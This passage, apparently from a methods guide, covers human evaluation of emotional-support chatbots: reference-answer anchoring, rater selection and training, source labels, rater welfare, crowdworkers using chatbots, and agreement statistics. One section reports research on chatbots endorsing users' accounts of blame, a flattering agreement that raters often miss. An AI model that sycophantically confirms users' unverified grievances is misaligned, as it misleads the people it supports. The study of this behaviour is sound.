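A visible reference can affect scores in two ways. If it comes with a number, raters may choose numbers near it because people tend to stay close to the first value they see, which is called anchoring. The text can also change what raters look for. A rater who has just read "it doesn't mean you're stupid" may start looking for reassurance and give reply C less credit because it offers a choice instead.

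Novikova, Dušek and Rieser found in *RankME* (2018) that crowdworkers rated replies more consistently when they compared each one with a standard reply valued at 100. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh tested whether the standard produced that consistency by anchoring the ratings. They randomly assigned 77 crowdworkers to four groups of 18 to 22. All of them rated 50 sets of replies from three chatbots for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Two groups saw a human reply as the standard, valued at 100, and the other two saw no standard. Within each pair, one group rated both qualities on one screen and the other rated them on separate screens.

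| Result | No reference | Reference with a value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, questions together | 58.92 | 72.94 |
| Mean rating, questions separate | 61.25 | 69.02 |
| Consistency of readability, questions together | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Consistency of coherence, questions together | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Consistency of readability, questions separate | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of coherence, questions separate | 0.15 | 0.73 |

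The reference answer raised the average rating by 14 points when the questions were together and by 8 when they were separate. Consistency, measured with an intraclass correlation, rose in three of the four comparisons. Raters who all drift towards 100 will also agree more, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

Some of the extra consistency may be genuine, though. On a scale with no limits, one person's 50 can mean the same as another's 80, and a fixed point gives everyone the same unit. Santhanam and colleagues also note that they always showed the text and the number together, so they can't tell which affected the ratings.

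The results also don't show whether the reference changed which chatbot won, because the researchers averaged each worker's ratings over the whole task. If the reference raises every system's score by 14 points, the ranking stays the same and little harm is done. The reference does harm when it raises scores more for replies that resemble it than for equally good replies that don't.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, looked for bias in people who rate translations with a reference visible and didn't find it. An earlier study had concluded that this bias was strong, because raters who saw the same reference agreed slightly more (an average kappa of 0.197) than raters who saw different ones (0.163). When Ma and colleagues corrected errors in how that study had calculated its margins of error, the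 intervals for the two averages overlapped.

They then ran a new experiment with 100 Chinese-to-English and 70 English-to-Spanish machine translations. Crowdworkers scored each translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against the machine's output as corrected by a professional. The corrected version differs from the output only where the output is wrong, so comparing the two can't lead workers to mark a translation down for harmless differences in wording. If the ordinary reference did lead them to do so, some translations would score badly against it and well against the correction, but hardly any did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 and 0.854 for the two language pairs. In one of the two clear exceptions, the reference contained a mistake.

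This is good evidence that attentive raters can disregard differences in wording, at least when each score averages 15 or more judgements, as it did here. It is weaker evidence for conversation. A correct translation has to mean the same as the reference, so raters only have to disregard differences in wording. Reply C doesn't mean the same as the reference answer, so a rater who uses the reference as a standard has to decide whether a different idea is just as good.

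### A reference with a score attached

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *RADE*, deliberately showed annotators a reference with a score already attached, along with the context and the chatbot's reply. To collect training data for an automatic scorer, they hired 40 annotators to rate chatbot replies in about 10,000 dialogues, some of them from EmpatheticDialogues. Annotators had to score the chatbot's reply higher than the reference if it was better and lower if it was worse, and could give the same score if there was no significant difference. They could also change the reference's score if they thought it was wrong.

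Under this rule, raters compare each reply with a fixed reference answer, which makes it easier for them to use the scale in the same way. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa between 0.53 and 0.55 on the three datasets. No group rated replies without the reference, so it is unknown how much the reference helped.

The rule also wastes part of the scale when the reference is weak. If the reference has a 4 out of 5, every better reply must get a 5, whether it is slightly or far better, and the other three scores are left for worse replies. This mattered less for the chatbots that Shi and colleagues used, which dated from 2023 and earlier, but it would produce a ceiling effect with models that usually beat the human reference.

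Their automatic scorer also takes the reference as input. After it was trained on the new ratings, its scores had a correlation of 0.863 with the annotators' on EmpatheticDialogues. Some of that correlation could arise because the scorer and the annotators used the same reference. A fairer test would use ratings from people who hadn't seen it.

### When one reference is too few

Scoring replies by their word overlap with a reference answer remains common. *PRCCF* (2026), a system for emotional-support conversations, reports BLEU and ROUGE-L against ESConv's crowdsourced replies, along with a human comparison. One reference can't represent all the good replies, so Gupta, Mehri and colleagues collected multiple references for *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019).

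Crowdworkers wrote four additional replies for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. In a check on 100 contexts, other workers considered 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. The program then compared each candidate *y* with every reference *r* in the set *R* and kept the best match:

score(*y*, *R*) = max *d*(*y*, *r*),

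where *d* is any measure of similarity, such as BLEU-2.

BLEU-2 scores correlated better with human ratings when each reply was compared with several reference answers instead of one. Over 500 replies to 100 contexts, the rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21. In one conversation, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and a chatbot says it will grab it and be right back. Raters gave this reply 5 out of 5, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 against the original reference, which asked how the meal had been. Adding new references raised the score to 0.33. Human replies scored below three of the four chatbots on BLEU-2 with one reference, but well above all four with several.

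A correlation of 0.21 is still weak, and more references would not have raised it much. The benefit grew quickly up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references for some messages than for others, because "What did you do yesterday?" has many more good answers than "Would you like to dance?".

Because the program keeps only the best match, adding a reference can raise a reply's score but never lower it. Extra references can therefore correct the scores of good replies that were rated too low, but not those of bad replies that were rated too high. Gupta and colleagues note that extra references also raise the scores of dull replies.

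In the driving-test example, reply B has nine of the reference's ten words in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.90. Reply C shares no words with the reference and scores 0. If another person adds a second reference, "Ouch, not again. Do you want to vent about it?", reply C shares six words with it in order, out of 16 in the reply and 10 in the reference, and its score rises to 0.46. Reply B still scores higher, at 0.90, even though it insults the user.

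Extra references may also help less as systems improve. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that for high-quality machine translations, using several references in the standard way did not bring BLEU closer to human judgement. The paper proposes another way of combining them that worked better.

### Checking the raters

Replies of known quality can reveal careless raters, and known bad replies are safer to use than known good ones. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes a rating method that mixes in artificially damaged translations, called "bad references", for this purpose. When Gupta and colleagues checked the new replies, they similarly added an irrelevant reply to each context and filtered out ratings from people who scored it highly.

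*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) extends the idea to live chats. Each crowdworker talked to six chatbots in random order, without knowing that one was built to give distorted and random replies. A statistical test checked whether the worker had scored the five real chatbots higher than the broken one. Strict and generous raters can both pass, because the test compares each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. The researchers also found that a broken chatbot was much easier and cheaper to make than a set of conversations that everyone would agree were excellent.

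Using a good reference reply to check raters can also bias the results. In *HEART*, GPT-5 finished far above ESConv's original replies. If an organiser used those replies and excluded everyone who scored the human reply below a chatbot's, this would remove most of the careful raters and keep the ones who happen to favour the human reply. The final result would then make people look better at replying than they are.

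Bad replies also have limits as checks on raters. Random text catches only raters who aren't reading at all. Reply B is a harder check because a rater who skims it will see a kind sentence. A rater who passes either check may still be unable to tell adequate support from good support.

### When to show, hide or omit it

Comparisons of chatbots on naturalness or emotional support are best done without a reference answer. The rubric already describes what a good reply does, and a single example would narrow that description.

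If a study tests whether a chatbot does as well as a person, the reference should have the same length limit as the other candidates, and raters should score it without knowing which one it is. They shouldn't see it anywhere else in the test. The results should include who wrote the reference and whether the writer was in a live chat or had time to think.

Raters should see the reference answer when it defines the target, for example when replies must match a particular writing style. It should be shown without a score, and a label such as "one possible reply" is better than "correct answer". Raters can score naturalness and emotional support first and see the reference only when they reach the style question.

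A team that wants to show raters a reference answer throughout the evaluation can first run a pilot in which only half of them see it. If every system's average score is about half a point higher with the reference, the reference has mostly shifted how raters use the scale. If scores are higher only for systems that reassure the user, the reference is changing what raters reward, and the team should stop showing it.

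## Choosing and instructing the raters

A team should decide what it wants to find out before it recruits raters, because people with different knowledge can judge different things, even if they use the same rubric. Only the person who failed the driving test can say whether reply C made them feel better. A stranger can say whether it reads like something a friend would type, and a counsellor can say whether offering a choice between venting and planning is good practice. The researchers running the study can say whether it keeps to the length limit.

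| Rater | Question they can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person who had the conversation | Did this reply help you, and what did you want from it? | May like a reply that does them no good |
| A lay observer | How does this reply come across to an ordinary reader? | Has to guess what the user wanted |
| A trained expert | Is this sound practice, and is any of it risky? | Costs more, and may value things that users don't |
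| The research team | Does the reply contain a particular feature, and do the instructions work? | Knows what result the study hopes for, and may recognise its own system |

The research team is well suited to test the rubric in a pilot and to label plain facts, such as whether a reply contains a list, but it shouldn't be the only judge of which system is best.

### How well observers guess what the user wanted

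For AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues collected judgements from the people who had the conversations. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots about randomly assigned topics such as debt, siblings or breakups. Afterwards they reviewed each conversation turn by turn and answered at least ten yes/no questions about every reply, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have preferred. A participant might record that a reply gave advice before asking any questions, and that they wished it hadn't. The chatbot then wrote a second reply using these preferences, and the participant wrote an ideal reply and compared all three in pairs.

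An observer can work out what a reply did from the transcript but has to guess what the participant would have preferred. All 11 language models tested were better at predicting the answers about what the reply had done (83% to 86% correct) than the answers about what the participant wanted (77% to 83%).

In a small pilot, three outside human annotators also found it hard to predict the participants' answers after reading seven of the conversations.

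| What the annotator had to predict | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies the participant preferred | 50% | 72% | 63% |
| Which behaviours the participant wanted | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| How well the replies met the participant's needs (four options) | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

One annotator guessed participants' preferences between replies no better than chance. Accuracy looks better for the behaviours participants wanted, but some of it probably comes from wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as a tone that suits the moment. The preference task may also have been unusually hard, because two of the three comparisons at each turn included the participant's own ideal reply, and people may like their own words for reasons a stranger can't see.

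The participants' own answers can also change over time. Annotator 3 had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, they matched their earlier preferences only 60% of the time and gave a different rating for how well the replies had met their needs. This is one person and one conversation, but it suggests asking users for their judgments straight away.

Without better evidence for matching observers to users by age or gender, a varied group is the safer choice. With two annotators, Lubrano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between sharing a participant's gender and predicting their answers on wanted behaviours. The correlation fell to 0.40, which could be chance, when they added a third annotator, a man whose participants were mostly women and who predicted their answers fairly well.

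Teams without access to the original users can ask observers a question they are able to answer, such as "Which reply would you most like to receive?" They can then report the answers as the observers' preferences, which don't show how the original users felt.

### What experts flag

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) hired 100 mental health professionals for *CounselBench* to rate replies to real questions from an online counselling site. Each read 20 replies, four to each of five questions. For each question, three replies came from language models and one came from a therapist on the site. The raters did not know who had written each reply or that any came from AI.

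The professionals gave Llama 3.3, the highest-scoring model, an average of 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.60 for the therapists' replies. A separate question asked whether the reply contained medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. For Llama, 14% of the answers were yes, twice the rate for GPT-4, which had a much lower overall score. A high overall score, even from an expert, therefore doesn't mean that a reply contains nothing risky, and the risk needs its own question. (The therapists' replies had the highest rate of all, 17%. Their authors were licensed, but they were advising strangers they had never assessed.)

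The professionals could answer "I am not sure" on medical advice and factual accuracy, which is better than forcing them to guess. They also copied out the passages behind their ratings and explained their reasons, writing more than 600 words each on average. Their comments showed, for example, that GPT-4 had occasionally recommended particular types of antidepressant, which average scores would not reveal.

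### Agreement that feels like support

Some faults are hard to see because they are pleasant to read. Suppose the learner writes, "The examiner failed me on purpose." A chatbot could soothe, by comforting the user ("That sounds infuriating"); reframe, by offering another way to see what happened ("Could he have been strict with everyone that day?"); or endorse, by agreeing with the user's account of why it happened or who is to blame ("He clearly had it in for you"). Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built the rubric in *What Users Cannot See* around these three behaviours.

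Researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post once with no instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges then scored the nearly 9,000 replies on nine behaviours, three for each kind of reply.

For each behaviour, the rater first decides whether it is present and, only if it is, scores its strength from 1 to 4. The invented replies below show how this works for one form of endorsing, which is stating a guess about someone's motives as a fact.

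| Reply to "The examiner failed me on purpose" | Present? | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds infuriating. What did he mark you down for?" | No | – |
| "It does seem like he was looking for faults." | Yes | 2 |
| "He clearly wanted you to fail." | Yes | 3 |
| "He failed you because he enjoys it, and he'll do it again." | Yes | 4 |

This format lets researchers report the share of replies that contain a behaviour, which is easier to understand than an average strength of 0.7. It also separates raters who overlook a behaviour from raters who notice it but disagree about how strong it is. Anyone copying the rubric should rewrite its lowest level, though. For this behaviour, strength 1 means "No endorsement", yet raters reach the strength question only after saying that endorsement is present. A reply that only attributes a view to the user could therefore count as endorsing it.

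The friend and therapist instructions both made the replies more soothing but had opposite effects on the other two behaviours. The table shows how much each behaviour changed, in standard deviations, compared with replies given no special instruction.

| Kind of behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

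Replies written as a friend stated guesses as facts 13 percentage points more often than replies written as a therapist, and agreed with the user about who was to blame 7 points more often. The friend replies were no more likely to intensify the emotion, so they usually expressed their agreement in a calm, kind tone.

To test whether people would notice differences between the replies, Chi and colleagues had two raters from a university counselling programme each code 60 of them. They also recruited 94 lay raters online. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies, without knowing which instruction had produced which reply, and answered simplified versions of the same questions. About three lay raters judged each reply, and the researchers took their majority vote.

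Both trained raters found an endorsing behaviour in 30 instances. The lay majority found it in 18 of these, a sensitivity of 60% (95% interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters found no such behaviour, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the specificity). The lay raters' average helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, were almost the same across conditions, at 2.73 with no instruction, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

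A preference vote can easily miss endorsement because people like others to agree with them. A rater who picks the reply they would most like to receive has no reason to mark down "He clearly had it in for you", and may even prefer it. Raters also see only the user's side, so they can't tell whether the examiner was unfair. And if every reply on the screen is comforting, raters may choose the most comforting one regardless of what else it does. Asking directly about endorsement helps only partly, since these lay raters were asked and still missed 12 of the 30 instances.

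However, the lay raters were not especially bad at judging endorsement. Sensitivity has to be read together with specificity, because a rater who ticks "present" every time never misses a case.

| Kind of behaviour | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.46 |

The last column would be 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. By this measure the lay majority was about equally good at all three, but it ticked soothing readily and endorsing reluctantly. The trained raters also found endorsing difficult, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. The 30 instances are those on which the trained raters agreed, so they are probably among the clearer ones.

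The similar helpfulness scores are also indirect evidence. Across the full set, the friend and therapist replies differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in how much they endorsed, so even raters who disliked endorsement might have rated the two sets similarly on average. A more direct test would compare the helpfulness scores of replies that do and don't endorse, regardless of the instruction.

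The study also doesn't show that endorsement harms anyone. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, and their raters were reading about other people's troubles. Nobody measured how the replies would have affected the feelings or actions of the people who wrote the posts. Endorsement is sometimes right, because a person who has suffered an injustice may need to hear someone say so. A reasonable approach is to let lay raters choose the reply they prefer, have trained raters record endorsement separately, and then examine whether the conversation justified it. Kumar and colleagues' results also favour using trained raters for this, because their experts agreed with one another far more than crowdworkers agreed with the experts.

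### When raters know who wrote the reply

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) measured the effect of source labels. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, 50 by people and 50 by GPT-4, which they had chosen as the most human-sounding from each source. They told some participants that a human had written all the advice and others that an AI had, regardless of who had written it. Each participant rated five texts on a scale from 1 to 5.

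In the first experiment, the AI-written advice averaged 4.13 for overall quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label. The human-written advice averaged 3.64 with a human label and 3.52 with an AI label. Neither difference between labels was significant by the researchers' standard. Nearly a third of the participants couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author, so the second experiment repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time, advice averaged 3.91 with a human label and 3.60 with an AI label. The human label also raised ratings of emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41, but had no significant effect on the other two kinds of empathy.

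The text affected ratings more than the label did. In the second experiment, AI-written advice averaged 4.05 for quality and human-written advice 3.46, nearly twice the gap between the labels. Both experiments excluded participants who misremembered the label, so the results apply to people who had noticed it.

Other evidence suggests that people can know a reply comes from AI and still rate it highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare AI and human replies to other people's experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than the human ones, including those by trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

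People may rate AI replies higher than human ones but still choose to receive a human's. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports three similar experiments in which participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died. They then chose a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the three experiments, but rated the AI replies higher in all of them. The gap in ratings was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 when crisis responders and highly rated amateurs had written them.

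In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with two of the researchers, Joshua Wenger calls this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". It is less puzzling given that participants chose a deck based on whom they wanted to hear from, before they saw any of the replies they rated. Wenger's colleague C. Daryl Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knows well, but the human writers in these experiments were strangers, so a personal tie can't explain the choices. Not everyone preferred the human deck, and in the first experiment a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

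Blinding removes the effect of labels that tell raters whether a person or a chatbot wrote a reply, but it also prevents the study from measuring how people respond to the source. That response matters in practice because chatbot users usually know they are talking to a chatbot. If a chatbot beats a human writer in a blind test, its replies read better to those raters, but the result doesn't show that people would turn to the chatbot first or that its replies would comfort them as much once they knew the source.

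When every reply comes from a chatbot, telling raters so does little harm, provided they don't know which system wrote which reply. If the test also includes human replies, it is worth adding a second group of raters who see truthful labels, and asking them before they read anything which source they would choose. The raters who see no labels should say at the end who they think wrote each reply. If most guess correctly, the style has revealed the source and the test wasn't really blind.

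### Training and workload

Training should match the rater's task. Someone who codes endorsement needs to learn what counts as endorsement. Lay raters who pick a favourite should be taught only how the task works, because lessons on good support would lead them to judge by the researchers' opinion instead of their own reaction.

For coding tasks, about ten practice replies are a reasonable start. Raters score each one, then see the agreed score and the reason for it. Pairs of replies that differ in one respect are especially useful. For example, "That sounds infuriating" and "He clearly had it in for you" are both warm, but only the second endorses the user's view. Chi and colleagues told their LLM judges to describe what the reply does without deciding whether it was the right thing to say, to score the strongest instance and not the average, and to ignore length. These rules would also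 help human raters. Afterwards, raters should score a few new replies without feedback, and those whose scores are still far from the agreed ones can repeat the training.

The instructions also need testing. Li and colleagues ran three pilot rounds with eight people before sending their questionnaire to the 100 professionals. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, the share of participants who failed the recall check fell from 31% to 17% after the researchers clarified the instructions, so when many raters fail a check, the task may be at fault.

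In an ordinary attention check, raters must give a particular answer, such as the top of the scale. Festor and colleagues put a check beside every text and discarded only the judgements where the participant failed it, 230 in the first experiment. This keeps the good judgements of someone who lost attention once. Researchers should exclude all judgements from anyone who fails repeatedly.

Tired raters make worse judgements, and they may also keep their conversations short. In AttuneBench, every extra turn meant more questions to answer and another ideal reply to write. The minimum was five turns, and 162 of the 200 conversations stopped at five or six. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the short conversations to the workload. To reduce it, they had a language model suggest which of the 36 yes/no questions applied to each reply, and participants could change the selection. This saves time,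 but it may steer participants away from faults the model missed.

The professionals in Li and colleagues' study spent around 40 minutes on 20 replies and earned $20 to $35. If raters are picking the best of five short replies, about 30 contexts in half an hour is a sensible limit to try in a pilot. The sessions are too long if raters spend much less time on the last ten contexts than on the first ten, or start choosing the reply listed first more often.

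### Looking after the raters

People who rate emotional support read about bereavement, abuse and sometimes suicide. Recruiters should name these subjects plainly before raters accept the work. Lubrano and colleagues asked applicants whether they were willing to discuss sensitive topics, let participants swap a topic that distressed them, and reminded them that they could withdraw. They also told participants that the chatbot was not a therapy tool and gave them someone to contact. The study accepted people with mental health diagnoses, who made up five of the eleven participants. The researchers didn't ask how uncomfortable each conversation had been, but they recommend that future studies do so.

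Raters who only read transcripts need similar protection. The team should spread the hardest material across sessions and let raters skip any context without losing pay. The last page can list support services and ask raters how the work affected them. The team should also record which contexts raters skip. If a third of them skip every conversation about a death, the remaining scores come from people who are less troubled by the subject and may judge a cold reply more leniently.

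### Raters who paste the task into a chatbot

A rater can copy the context and five replies into a chatbot, ask which is best and click the answer. The test then measures the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, studied this kind of shortcut in a survey about drones and privacy, with 250 participants in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, these signs pointed to chatbot use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where researchers recruit paid participants. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases, but the gap is so large that the choice of recruitment site probably matters more than any later check.

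The usual screens for chatbot use work poorly. Chatbots can pass standard attention checks, and a minimum time would not have caught the people suspected of using them, whose median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. Switching between browser tabs was also a poor sign, because people do it for many reasons. An open question worked better. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". That question will lose its value as chatbots change.

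Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of responses when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. They found that 29% of responses were very poor, such as "yes" in answer to an open question, and they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot. Politely asking participants not to use AI may work better. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked showed signs of using it, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

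These checks need adapting for a rating test. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for participants who copied the survey's text and then pasted in text from elsewhere, but a rater who only clicks on a favourite doesn't need to paste anything. The test page should therefore record when someone copies a context or reply, and ask for a one-sentence reason on about every fifth context so that pasting can be detected too. A rater can still send a chatbot a screenshot, so a lack of copying doesn't prove that they judged the replies themselves.

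High agreement between raters doesn't prove that they did the work themselves, since several people using the same chatbot would probably agree unusually well. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had noticed AI-written answers in their own studies, 32% mentioned close similarity between different workers as a sign. The most common sign was an AI-like writing style, at 64%, and 39% of the 44 had rejected submissions. Refusing to pay someone because their writing sounds like AI is risky, since some people write that way. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. A rating team can do the same, set its exclusion rule before looking at the scores, and report the result with and without the suspected raters.

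## Measuring agreement and deciding how many judgements are enough

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each pick the best of five replies in 100 contexts and choose the same reply 50 times. Whether that is good agreement depends on how often two people picking at random would have matched.

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, here 50%. Picks spread evenly over five options would match 20% of the time by chance, and kappa corrects for this:

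kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.375. If they had chosen between two replies instead, each winning about half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%. The same 50 matches would then give a kappa of 0, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. If Ana calls 90% of replies supportive and Ben calls 60% supportive, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters and calculates chance agreement from all their answers pooled together. It allows different people to judge different items, as long as each item gets the same number of judgements.

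Fleiss' kappa is based on how many pairs of raters agree. In the earlier invented example, six of ten raters picked reply C, three picked A and one picked E. Ten raters form 45 pairs. The six who chose C form 15 matching pairs and the three who chose A form three, so 18 of the 45 pairs match, or 40%. If raters divide in the same way in other contexts, and the picks over the whole test are spread evenly across five options, kappa is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25. Kappa can therefore be low even when a reply gets three times as many picks as expected by chance.

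### Agreement on scores and rankings

Both of these kappas treat a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, no better than a 1 against a 5. This suits picks, where C is no closer to D than to A, but it wastes information when raters give scores. In an invented example, Ana and Ben score the driving-test replies for emotional support:

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
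| Ben | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

They match exactly on only two replies but never differ by more than a point. Weighted kappa gives them credit for this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

With quadratic weights, disagreement is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores. For Ana and Ben it is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Pairing Ana's scores with Ben's at random would give 3.72 on average, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/3.72 = 0.84.

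Krippendorff's alpha uses almost the same formula for any number of raters and still works when some scores are missing, so it is convenient when each rater sees only some of the replies. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, using squared differences for scores or "same" and "different" for picks.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

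ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters. An ICC can describe a single rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. It is higher for the average, so researchers have to state which one they report.

Kendall's W measures how similarly raters rank the same items. With *m* raters and *n* items, the analyst adds up the ranks each item received and calculates *S*, the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average. Without ties,

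W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

W is 1 when every rater ranks the items in the same order, but it isn't corrected for chance. With *m* raters, random rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two raters and 0.25 for four.

The table applies all these measures to Ana's and Ben's ten scores.

| Measure | Result | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 40% | A plain description, next to another measure |
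| Fleiss' kappa | 0.21 | Picks or categories from three or more raters |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | Picks or categories from two raters |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.84 | Scores from two raters |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.85 | Scores from any number of raters, with gaps |
| ICC (single rater, agreement) | 0.87 | Scores from raters who all judge the same replies |
| Kendall's W (adjusted for ties) | 0.95 | Rankings |

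Five replies are far too few for a real estimate of agreement. But every row uses the same scores, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.95 comes from the choice of measure. A reader who saw only one of these figures would learn more about that choice than about the raters.

### When nearly every reply gets the same score

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge whether 200 replies are supportive, and each says yes to 95% of them.

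| | Ben: supportive | Ben: not supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: supportive** | 181 | 9 |
| **Ana: not supportive** | 9 | 1 |

The two raters agree on 182 of the 200 replies, or 91%. But two people who each say yes 95% of the time will agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of replies, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05.

The low kappa is a fair warning here, although many researchers see low kappa despite high agreement as a defect of the statistic. Ben agreed with Ana on only one of the ten replies she called unsupportive. If the test is meant to find replies that might hurt someone, these two raters can't yet do that reliably. Kappa's weakness here is that it depends on very few replies. If both raters had rejected three of the same replies instead of one, agreement would have risen only to 93%, but kappa would have risen to 0.26.

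Safety scores for chatbots are often this lopsided. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two co-authors with psychiatric training scored nine models' replies to 500 counselling messages. Every model averaged above 4.5 out of 5 for safety, and the share of safety scores that were 4 or higher ranged from 90% to 99.8% across models. The paper gives no agreement statistic.

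Kappa would not have been very informative for safety, because GPT-4o scored 3 or lower on only two of its 500 replies. If two raters each marked two replies as unsafe but chose different ones, they would agree on 99.2% of replies, yet kappa would be about 0. It would be 0.50 if they chose one reply in common and 1 if they chose the same two. Guidance is better suited to measuring agreement, because the share of scores at 3 or lower ranged from 8.4% for GPT-4o to 77.6% for Qwen-3.

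Broken replies, by contrast, can inflate agreement. In one of Badawi and colleagues' conversations, Qwen-2.5 produced no coherent text and got 0 for all six qualities, although the scale was meant to start at 1. Any two raters will agree about an empty reply, so a few such replies can raise an ICC considerably without showing that the raters can tell good support from bad. Broken replies should therefore be counted separately.

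When scores are lopsided, the report should include the table of counts and the agreement on each answer separately. Agreement on "not supportive" is twice the number of replies both raters rejected, divided by the two raters' total rejections, or 2 × 1 / (10 + 10) = 10%. Agreement on "supportive" is 95%. Adding harder contexts also helps, since they produce more replies that raters might reject.

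Picks have the same problem when one system is much better than the others. Suppose the systems behind C, A and E win 60%, 30% and 10% of the picks in every context. Chance agreement based on those shares is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, which is higher than the 40% of pairs that matched, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.11. It is negative because the raters agree only on which system is best overall, and the chance correction removes that agreement. Setting chance agreement at one in five instead gives a kappa of 0.25. Either figure can be useful, but the report has to include the definition of chance.

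### Why published figures can't be ranked

Studies of emotional support often report a single agreement figure, but the tasks differ widely between studies. In *ESC-Skills*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) asked people to score replies for empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked which of two replies was better on each of five aspects. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) had volunteers score whole conversations. The annotators for *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* labelled traits of the help-seeker, such as how much they resisted help, so their agreement doesn't measure how consistently people judge replies.

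| Source | Task and scale | Material | Reported agreement | The paper's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Three annotators, scores from 1 to 5 | 100 ESConv contexts | Fleiss' kappa 0.54 | "Moderate" |
| Wang and colleagues | Four evaluators, better of two or a tie | 100 contexts per pair of models | Fleiss' kappa 0.39 | "Fair" |
| *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* | Labels with three or four options for five traits | 60 dialogues | Percent agreement 57% on average | None |
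| Zhou and colleagues | Four annotators, scores from 1 to 5 | 192 conversations | Kendall's W 0.579 | "Great" |

Three of the four figures fall between 0.54 and 0.58, but they represent different levels of agreement. The formula (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of raters, converts W into the average rank correlation between pairs of raters. For four annotators, a W of 0.579 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Zhou and colleagues also report a W of 0.971 for two LLM judges, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.94.

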